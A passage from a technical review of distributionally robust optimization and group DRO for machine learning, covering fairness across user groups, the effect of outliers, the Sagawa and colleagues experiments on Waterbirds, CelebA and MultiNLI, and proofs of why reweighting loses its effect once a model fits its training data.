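in the next round, where $R$ is the group's expected loss, $\nu(R)$ is the fraction of users who stay and $b$ is the number of newcomers. Suppose the fraction who leave equals the error rate and 1,000 newcomers arrive in each group every round. A group with a 10% error rate then settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. ERM weights groups by size, so the larger group now counts five times as much in training.

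This can happen even if both groups start out equal in size. In a simple example, one group is at −1, the other is at 1, and the model is a single number chosen to minimize the average distance to all users. When the groups are the same size, 0 is a fair solution. If either group has just one extra user, the ERM solution becomes that group's position.

Chi-square DRO helps because a large enough ball contains every group's distribution, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on each group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the factor of ½, so a group with share $\alpha$ needs a radius of $1/\alpha-1$. They state the result with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 81 for a 10% group when 9 would be enough. The bound still holds at the larger radius, but it is looser.

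If the robust loss stays low enough, every group keeps enough users for the same ceiling to apply in the next round. This condition depends on how users react to errors, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify. They expect the ceiling to be tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss, but it is loose when a well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, because the adversarial weight then goes to those few.

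Their simulation used two groups that a single linear boundary could classify well, although the best boundary for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Under ERM, accuracy on the minority group fell quickly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while under DRO it stayed at about 80%. In a separate test with a minority of only 1%, DRO was still 75% accurate on that group.

The user study used autocomplete systems built from 366,361 tweets, with the share written in African-American English varying from 10% to 90%. Crowdworkers retyped tweets in either that dialect or Standard American English and answered a survey, giving 1,000 responses. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention in the other group fell slightly.

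These figures come partly from a simulation. Hashimoto and colleagues interpolated the survey answers and computed how the groups would have grown or shrunk over many rounds of use. The workers also typed whichever dialect the researchers assigned them. Under DRO, the minority ended up happier than the majority, apparently because users cared more about completing slang than common words. So the study shows that DRO can please an underserved group, but some of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users wanted.

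Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the people it protects may not be the demographic group that needs protection. They also left open whether an algorithm can be fair to unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

### Outliers in real datasets

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*DORO*, 2021) first trained small neural networks on COMPAS, a table of criminal recidivism records with 5,049 training examples. CVaR-DRO and chi-square DRO both had lower accuracy than ERM, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes over the data. Yet the robust training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimization seemed to be working.

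They then trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the DRO methods became stable and accurate. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset made the DRO methods unstable and less accurate again but hardly affected ERM.

The label-flipping test is more convincing than the deletion test. Deleting the fifth of the data with the highest loss removes hard but correctly labelled examples along with bad ones, so an improvement doesn't prove that the deleted examples were errors. The flipped labels were known to be wrong, and the harm they did is consistent with the steeper-loss theorem, by which DRO magnifies the influence of confident mistakes.

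In their remedy, Zhai and colleagues assume that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data are outliers. For each batch, the algorithm discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and applies CVaR-DRO or chi-square DRO to the rest. In their best CelebA run with CVaR, a batch held 400 photographs, $\varepsilon$ was 0.005 and $\alpha$ was 0.2. The algorithm therefore discarded the 2 photographs with the highest loss and trained on roughly the next 80. An example that it discards in one pass can return later if its loss falls.

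The table lists average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. CelebA and CivilComments each have 16 overlapping groups here, so the CelebA figures aren't comparable with results on the usual four groups.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR-DRO | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
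| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

On CelebA, plain DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 14 points, but average accuracy fell by almost as much. DORO, which discards outliers, kept the gain, and its CVaR version recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The other two datasets show much less benefit. ERM and DORO differ by less than one point on COMPAS, and the 95% confidence intervals of ERM and both DORO versions overlap on CivilComments.

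The CelebA gain also depends heavily on tuning. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 instead of 0.1, CVaR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, below ERM's. All these figures come from models that Zhai and colleagues selected using group-labelled validation data. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, about the same as ERM's 45.8%, and chi-square DRO's fell to 20.7%. Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR loss on the validation data didn't restore the robust methods' gains either.

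Better optimization probably wouldn't fix this. A small batch gives a biased estimate of the CVaR objective; in the extreme case of one example per batch, the worst example is the only example and training reduces to ERM. Mehta, Roulet and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction*, correct the bias by keeping a running table of every training example's loss. On Amazon reviews from WILDS, with a related objective that also emphasizes high losses, their worst-group error was 77.4%, compared with 77.5% for a rival optimizer. Their results were much steadier, but the average barely moved. (They compared ways of minimizing the same objectives, so this isn't a test against ERM.)

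### What a high loss can mean

Suppose an ERM model gives each of three CelebA photographs only a 5% chance of having its recorded label, "blond". One shows a blond man, another shows a blond woman in such poor light that her hair looks brown, and the third shows a brown-haired woman mislabelled as blond. All three have a cross-entropy loss of about 3.0, so an adversary that uses only the losses cannot distinguish them. But learning from the blond man should help the model classify other blond men, while learning from the dark photograph may not help at all and learning from the wrong label does harm.

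Discarding the examples with the highest losses can't fully separate these cases. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so a filter that removes 0.5% of the data could in principle remove more than half of them.

Zhai and colleagues prove that no filter or other algorithm can always choose the better model from the training data alone. Suppose model A has no loss on 99% of the data and a very high loss on 1%, while model B has a moderate loss on all of it. If the 1% is a real minority, B may be the better choice under CVaR, but if it is a set of recording errors, A is better. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no way to tell which model is better.

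They also show that, if the losses have bounded variance, the confusion can cause an unavoidable excess in CVaR proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\alpha$. Cutting the share of outliers $\varepsilon$ from 4% to 1% therefore only halves the excess, and protecting smaller minorities (a smaller $\alpha$) makes it larger. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds how far a small change in the data distribution can move CVaR. This bound also grows with the square root of the size of the change, and the paper proves that no better rate is possible without stronger assumptions about extreme losses.

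Telling these examples apart therefore requires information beyond their losses. A second annotator could catch the wrong label and would probably hesitate over the dark photograph. A group label, or a record of where each example came from, would identify the blond man. Researchers can also train on half of the high-loss examples and see whether the loss falls on the other half. If it does, the examples share a pattern that the model can learn. This would rule out purely random labelling errors, but not systematic ones.

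Tuning on a small extra sample can also help. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, groups varied continuously from common to very rare. They chose the radius and the divergence using 100 examples from a moderately uncommon group, and the resulting model did well on a much rarer group with little loss in average performance.

### Adult with shifted education

A more recent experiment seems to show that DRO doesn't help without groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict whether people in the Adult census data earn more than $50,000. The training data had equal shares of each education level, while the test data kept the natural mix.

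| Method | Mean of the six group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Their method | 71.5% | 61.3% |

The "DRO" in this comparison is a Wasserstein method that perturbs the inputs, so the experiment doesn't test CVaR-DRO or f-divergence DRO. The paper's method combines such perturbations with group DRO.

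The scores also depend on how the groups were defined. Konti and colleagues crossed three racial categories with the income label. A model that predicts low income for everybody would score 100% on three groups and 0% on the other three, for a mean of 50%, which is close to the DRO model's score. The same model would be right about 76% of the people in the dataset. The low scores thus mostly come from predicting the rarer label, high income, too seldom, and group DRO corrects that by giving the high-income groups more weight.

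Education seems to have mattered little. When Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 90% to 10%, ERM's mean group accuracy stayed near 55% and its worst-group accuracy stayed below 10%. The ERM baseline also looks weak. If its accuracy on the low-income groups was close to 100%, it recognized only about one in ten high earners on average across the three high-income groups. Hu and colleagues' linear ERM model had an error rate of 15.3% on Adult, so it must have recognized more than a third of high earners, although it trained on a different mix of education levels.

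### A 2026 test on CivilComments

*PERO* (2026) still includes CVaR-DRO among the objectives for adapting a foundation model to classify encrypted network traffic. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tests reweighting without groups more directly, on the 16 groups of CivilComments with 20 repetitions. CVaR-DRO reached a mean accuracy of 83.5% but a worst-group accuracy of only 23.0%. Chi-square DRO reached 79.8% and 24.7%, respectively.

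ERM had the highest mean accuracy in the comparison but failed on the worst group. A modified group DRO, which uses group labels and partly allows for contaminated data, beat ERM's worst-group accuracy by 49.4 points, though its mean accuracy was 6.3 points lower. The CVaR figure is far below the 63.9% that Zhai and colleagues got on the same 16 groups. Differences in models and tuning may explain much of that gap, but CVaR-DRO showed no clear advantage over ERM on this dataset in either experiment.

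## How much does group DRO gain, and with what regularization?

Group labels supply some of the information that losses alone lack. In the earlier example, the brown-haired woman mislabeled as blond is one of 22,880 training examples in CelebA's blond women group (*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 2026), so her high loss hardly changes that group's average. The blond man belongs to a much smaller group, where high losses are common.

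Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019 how much this information helps large neural networks. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. According to their slides, an ERM model trained on Waterbirds misclassified 3% of birds on average, but about 21% of landbirds on water and 40% of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land are so rare in training that a 40% error rate on them adds less than half a percentage point to the average.

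### The algorithm

An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and pick a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
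3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell .$$

Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and an example from one group has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to 0.25 × 1.22 = 0.305. Dividing all four weights by their sum then gives 0.289 for that group and 0.237 for each of the others.

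These small changes compound. If the weights start out equal, each is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q \times \text{the group's total loss so far})$. If one group's loss is always 1 higher than another's, its weight will be about seven times as large after 20 draws from each. If the losses then become equal, the ratio stops growing.

For convex, bounded losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between their group DRO algorithm's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes about four times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In practice, the algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

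On small datasets, the group weights can still collapse onto a single hard group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), in which one group had only five training scans, describes this happening when the step size for the weights is high, and adds a penalty that pulls the weights back toward equality.

### Three training regimes

Sagawa and colleagues first trained the networks to convergence with standard settings, for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.

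They then tried two kinds of regularization, which here means keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters. The usual $\lambda$ for ResNet50 is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For early stopping, they trained for only one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI.

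| Regime | Dataset | Worst-group training accuracy: ERM | Group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| To convergence | CelebA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| To convergence | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
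| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

(After a single epoch, training accuracy is often lower than test accuracy, probably because the training figure includes predictions from before the network had learned much.)

On CelebA and MultiNLI, group DRO performed almost the same as standard training (ERM) at convergence. Both methods fitted nearly every training example, which left almost no training loss for the worst-case objective to reduce.

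Sagawa and colleagues write that the two methods performed similarly, but their table shows an exception on Waterbirds, where group DRO has a 17-point advantage. The test group is large enough that sampling error is only about two points. One possible explanation is that many different networks fit all 4,795 training photographs, and giving the small groups extra weight early in training may lead to a better one. Differences between training runs could also contribute, but the table doesn't report them.

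With regularization, group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on all three datasets. Its average test accuracy was at most 3 points lower than ERM's with the same regularization, and it was slightly higher on Waterbirds with the strong penalty.

However, the widest gaps in the table exaggerate the benefit. The 79-point difference on Waterbirds compares group DRO with an ERM model that had trained once on each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO picks groups with equal probability, so in the same number of draws it trains on each of those images about 21 times. ERM did much better on that group when it trained for longer.

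### Why regularization helps one method and can hurt the other

Group DRO acts on the worst group's training accuracy, while regularization shrinks the generalization gap, the drop from training to new examples.

On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy at convergence was 100.0% in training but 41.1% on test data. With the strong penalty, the figures were 93.4% and 86.7%, which reduced the gap from 59 points to 7. The penalty reduced ERM's gap even further, to less than 3 points, but ERM's worst-group training accuracy had fallen to 40.4%.

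A network that can't memorize every exception has to get some training examples wrong. ERM minimizes the average loss, which errors on small groups raise the least. Misclassifying every blond man in the training set would lower average accuracy by just 0.85 points. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, so the same mistakes would make its objective very high. The network therefore has to use features that also work for blond men, presumably the hair more than the face.

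The same pattern appears when networks are trained with extra weight on small groups instead of group DRO. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that strong L2 regularization lowered the worst-group error of large networks trained this way on CelebA, Waterbirds and a synthetic dataset, while the error of those trained with ERM stayed the same or got worse. Even with regularization, larger networks could still have a higher worst-group error than smaller ones on CelebA and the synthetic data.

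No single form of regularization worked for every network. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none improved BERT's worst-group accuracy. Stopping after three epochs, already the recommended training length for BERT, did help. Group DRO's 11.7-point gain on MultiNLI therefore came with ordinary settings, and its failure came from training for much longer than usual.

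The image experiments with a strong penalty also used a lower learning rate, 100 times lower than usual on Waterbirds and 10 times lower on CelebA. The penalty interacts with batch normalization, a step in ResNet50 that rescales the network's internal signals. ERM and group DRO used the same rates, so the comparison between them is fair, but the lower learning rate may explain part of the change from one regime to another.

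More recent results with language models support the advice to regularize, but not the expectation that group DRO will help by default. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller models, though this doesn't show that the worst group did worse. With their modified version of group DRO, stronger regularization improved results for all nine groups and narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

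### An adjustment for small groups

Even with a strong penalty, the drop from training to test accuracy varied widely between groups. For group DRO on Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Test accuracy on the smallest group was 84.6%, so its training accuracy must have been 100%. This group had the worst test accuracy, but its training performance gave little basis for increasing its weight.

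Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the drop to each group's training loss $\hat L_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{\hat L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the trainer tunes. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on how far training and test losses can differ. On Waterbirds, the best validation result came with $C = 2$, which gives these adjustments:

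| Group | Training examples | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.27 |

Even if the network fits all 56 waterbirds on land perfectly, their adjusted loss is 0.27. Lowering the loss on landbirds on land below about 0.23 therefore can't reduce the maximum adjusted loss, so training can concentrate on the small group. The same adjustment wouldn't change ERM, because it would add the same constant to every model's average loss.

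On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the penalty had already made the drops more even there. CelebA's groups are also much larger, so with the same $C$, the adjustment differs between the smallest and largest groups by only about a fifth as much as on Waterbirds.

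The formula is a rule of thumb, since it uses only a group's size, not how hard the group is to learn. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) keep the dependence on group size in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, where they also let examples shift within each group and scale the permitted shift by $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

### Comparison with fixed weights

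A trainer who knows the groups could give the small ones more weight from the start. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often, which they call upweighting. Their group DRO algorithm also samples the groups equally, so the main difference is that its weights change with the losses.

For each method, this comparison uses the L2 penalty and stopping point that gave the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives test results, with standard deviations for the worst group in brackets.

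| Dataset | Average: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

These figures are the best basis for judging the gain, because each method could use the settings that suited it. Group DRO beat ERM's worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. (Later studies got higher scores from ERM with better tuning.)

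Upweighting alone, without adaptive weights, achieved most of the gain on the image datasets: 24 of the 28 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. The standard deviations imply that the CelebA test set has only about 180 blond men. If they were the worst group for both methods, group DRO classified only about ten more of their photographs correctly than upweighting did. The standard deviations also do not include variation between training runs.

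Group DRO was also tuned over more settings than the other methods. On each image dataset, it had eight combinations of penalty and group adjustment, with the adjustment available at one penalty strength, while the other methods had three penalties. On Waterbirds, group DRO's earlier results without the adjustment were 84.6% and 86.0%, both below upweighting's 88.0%, although the wider search might have improved them.

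On MultiNLI, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 13 points higher than that of upweighting, which did slightly worse than ERM. Upweighting samples all groups equally, which increases the influence of the smallest group, 0.74% of the training data, about 23-fold. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a group's relative weight once its loss falls, whereas upweighting keeps it fixed.

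They tried only one set of fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't rule out that another set would have matched group DRO. For convex losses, as described earlier, some fixed mixture of the data always has the DRO solution as a minimizer. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for losses that are not convex. It has two data points, and these numbers fit it:

| Model | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Largest loss |
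|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

DRO picks model C. With fixed weights that sum to one, C's weighted loss is always 0.6. But at least one point has a weight of 0.5 or less, and the model that fails only on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss always picks A or B.

This could not happen if the loss were convex, because a model halfway between A and B would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, and C would not be the DRO solution. The example proves that fixed weights can fail with a neural network, but not that they do fail on any of the three datasets.

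### Known groups and balanced validation data

The main experiments used the same groups in the training objective and the test score, so the results show how well group DRO handles a spurious correlation that the trainer has already identified.

Sagawa and colleagues relaxed this condition in one experiment. On CelebA, they replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that were not part of the problem: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Combined with hair color, these made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained on the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. So the groups don't have to be exact for group DRO to help, though lipstick is a close substitute for gender in celebrity photographs.

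Random errors in the group labels can also lower worst-group accuracy considerably. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) corrupted these labels for five methods that use them, including group DRO. With 50% noise, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.6 to 18.6 points, depending on the method.

The experiments also assume that each group looks the same in training and testing. When Jo and colleagues split the data differently, so that the minority group itself differed between training and testing, existing robust methods did badly.

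Finally, Sagawa and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to choose the penalty, the stopping point and the adjustment. On Waterbirds, these data had the same balanced backgrounds as the test set, so tuning on them gives a method information about the test distribution, as *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes. Sagawa and colleagues say that a skewed validation set would probably make tuning harder and noisier. If their validation set of about 1,200 photographs had had the same mix of groups as the training data, it would have held 14 waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one more of them would have lowered the accuracy on that group by 7 points.

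Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and several other correction methods with little data and the same strong spurious correlation in the validation set as in the training set. They found that the shortage of minority examples made tuning and model selection unreliable.

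## Why does the gain vanish when a network fits its training data perfectly?

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO and ERM both had almost no training loss at convergence. That alone doesn't explain why their test results on CelebA and MultiNLI matched, because the extra weight on small groups could still have led training to a better solution. Proofs rule out this possibility for linear models and very wide networks.

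### Weights that fade during training

Importance weighting is the simplest way to emphasize some examples: it multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number no longer clearly depended on the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label, compared with 78% of the random seeds for a single weighting. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which makes agreement easier.)

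The effect of the weights also faded in BERT models fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, but with the more extreme weights this took over 100 epochs. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so ordinary fine-tuning may stop long before the weights lose their influence.

An L2 penalty restored some of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. In a residual network with batch normalization, the importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but without it the effect disappeared. Byrd and Lipton couldn't identify the mechanism. ResNet50 also uses batch normalization, which may partly explain group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds at convergence.

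### A class that includes most DRO algorithms

DRO changes its weights during training, so a result about fixed weights doesn't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define a broader class. A generalized reweighting algorithm gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$, with weights that sum to one, and updates the model by

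$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$.

ERM sets every weight to $1/n$. Importance weighting uses other fixed weights, CVaR-DRO puts the weight on the examples that currently have the highest losses, and group DRO divides each group's weight among its examples. Wasserstein DRO is outside the class because its adversary can move the inputs themselves.

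### The linear case

Take a linear model $f(x)=\theta\cdot x$ with more parameters than training examples, and assume that no training input is a weighted sum of the others. With the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, each step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\sum_i q_i\,(y_i-\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

Each step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights affect only how much of each input is added, so if training starts at $\theta_0$, the parameters always have the form $\theta_0+\sum_i a_i x_i$.

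Only one vector of this form fits all the data. Suppose there were two, and call their difference $v$. Both give the right output on every training input, so $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every $i$. But $v$ is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so $v\cdot v=0$. Then $v$ is zero, and the two vectors are the same. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must therefore converge to this solution, however the weights changed during training.

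Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight converges to a positive number. Group DRO can meet the condition on weights, because its group weights stop changing if all the losses become small quickly enough. CVaR-DRO may not meet it, because with $\alpha=0.2$ it gives zero weight to about 80% of the examples at any moment, and that set of examples can keep changing. The uniqueness argument applies to CVaR-DRO only if the training loss reaches zero.

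An example with two training points shows both the early effect of the weights and its disappearance. The input (1, 0, 1) has label 1, the input (0, 1, 1) has label −1, and training starts with all parameters at zero. The parameters then always have the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and the solution is (1, −1, 0). Here are the parameters along the way, with a learning rate of 0.1:

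| Steps | Equal weights | 90% of the weight on the first example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | (0.09, −0.01, 0.08) |
| 10 | (0.40, −0.40, 0) | (0.46, −0.12, 0.34) |
| 100 | (0.99, −0.99, 0) | (0.87, −0.76, 0.11) |
| 1,000 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

After ten steps, the unevenly weighted model still gives the second example a positive output, although its label is −1. After 1,000 steps, the two models are the same.

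Infinitely many other parameter vectors fit both points, such as (0, −2, 1), but training from zero can't reach them. Starting from (0, 0, 1) instead changes the result to (2/3, −4/3, 1/3), again for any positive weights. Zhai and colleagues conclude from this that more training data or a better starting point, such as a better pretrained model, can change the solution where reweighting can't.

### Adding a penalty

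Now add the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which pulls the parameters back toward their starting point. The solution still has the form $\theta_0+\sum_i a_i x_i$, but setting the gradient to zero now gives

$$y_i-\theta\cdot x_i=\frac{\mu\,a_i}{q_i}.$$

The left side is the error that remains on example $i$. Training no longer fits every point exactly, and an example with a higher weight tends to keep a smaller error. For the two points above, with a start at zero, the solutions are:

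| Penalty $\mu$ | Weights | Solution | Output for label 1 | Output for label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50/50 | (0.83, −0.83, 0) | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0.1 | 90/10 | (0.75, −0.58, 0.17) | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| 0.001 | 50/50 | (1.00, −1.00, 0) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.001 | 90/10 | (1.00, −0.99, 0.00) | 1.00 | −0.99 |

The choice of weights makes a clear difference with the larger penalty, but with the smaller one, both models fit the data almost exactly and are almost the same.

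Zhai and colleagues demonstrate this on six MNIST images, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. With no penalty or with $\mu=0.1$, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and the same parameters. With $\mu=10$, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods ended at different parameters. How large $\mu$ must be to separate the methods depends on the scale of the inputs. The results confirm the algebra, but an experiment with six images and no test set gives no evidence about how real networks behave under a shift.

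### Very wide networks

A neural network isn't linear in its parameters, but a very wide one can fit the data by moving each parameter only slightly. Its output then stays close to

$$f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),$$

which is linear in the parameters. The gradients at the start take the place of the inputs, and they stay fixed during training. The argument for linear models then carries over, provided that the approximation holds throughout training. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does under these conditions:

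- The network is fully connected, with a smooth activation function and an output layer whose weights start at zero.
- Training uses the squared loss and a small learning rate, and it continues indefinitely.
- Every example's weight converges to a positive number.
- The gradients at the training inputs are linearly independent.

With high probability over the random initialization, the final outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network then differ by at most a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the layers. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound. The bound holds for any test input of length at most 1, whether or not the input resembles the training data, so under these conditions the two networks' outputs differ only slightly under any shift.

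A second theorem covers training with an L2 penalty. If the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the reweighted network's outputs are within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ (plus the same term for the width) of those of an ERM network trained without a penalty. Regularization must therefore raise the training loss noticeably before reweighting can make much difference, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the difference will be an improvement.

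### Classification

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic or cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters still lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit while their direction converges.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading that Byrd and Lipton had observed. For linear models, training with any fixed positive weights leads to the max-margin classifier, just as ERM does. This classifier is the unit-length parameter vector with the largest minimum margin over the training examples.

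To see why the weights drop out, note that the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$ when the margin $m$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)} ,$$

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 5, but a negligible one when they are around 500.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to example weights that change during training, as long as they converge to positive numbers. They can't extend it to wide networks in the same way, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation eventually fails. They prove a weaker theorem for networks trained with an L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters finite. If the training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, the network makes the same predictions as a max-margin classifier that doesn't depend on the example weights, but only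 for test inputs on which that classifier's margin exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\ln 2\varepsilon}$.

Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers the threshold by only 45%. Reweighting could still change the predictions for inputs near the boundary, where examples from rare groups may often lie. The theoretical case against reweighting is therefore weaker for classification with neural networks than for regression.

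These theorems also concern training loss rather than training accuracy. A classifier with a margin of 1 on every example has perfect accuracy but a logistic loss of 0.31, so weights can still matter. This is consistent with group DRO's gains on Waterbirds under a strong penalty, where it still classified nearly all the training data correctly.

### Larger models and memorization

The max-margin classifier often does poorly on some groups, though in principle it could do well on all of them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* examines why, using models of different sizes, all trained with extra weight on small groups.

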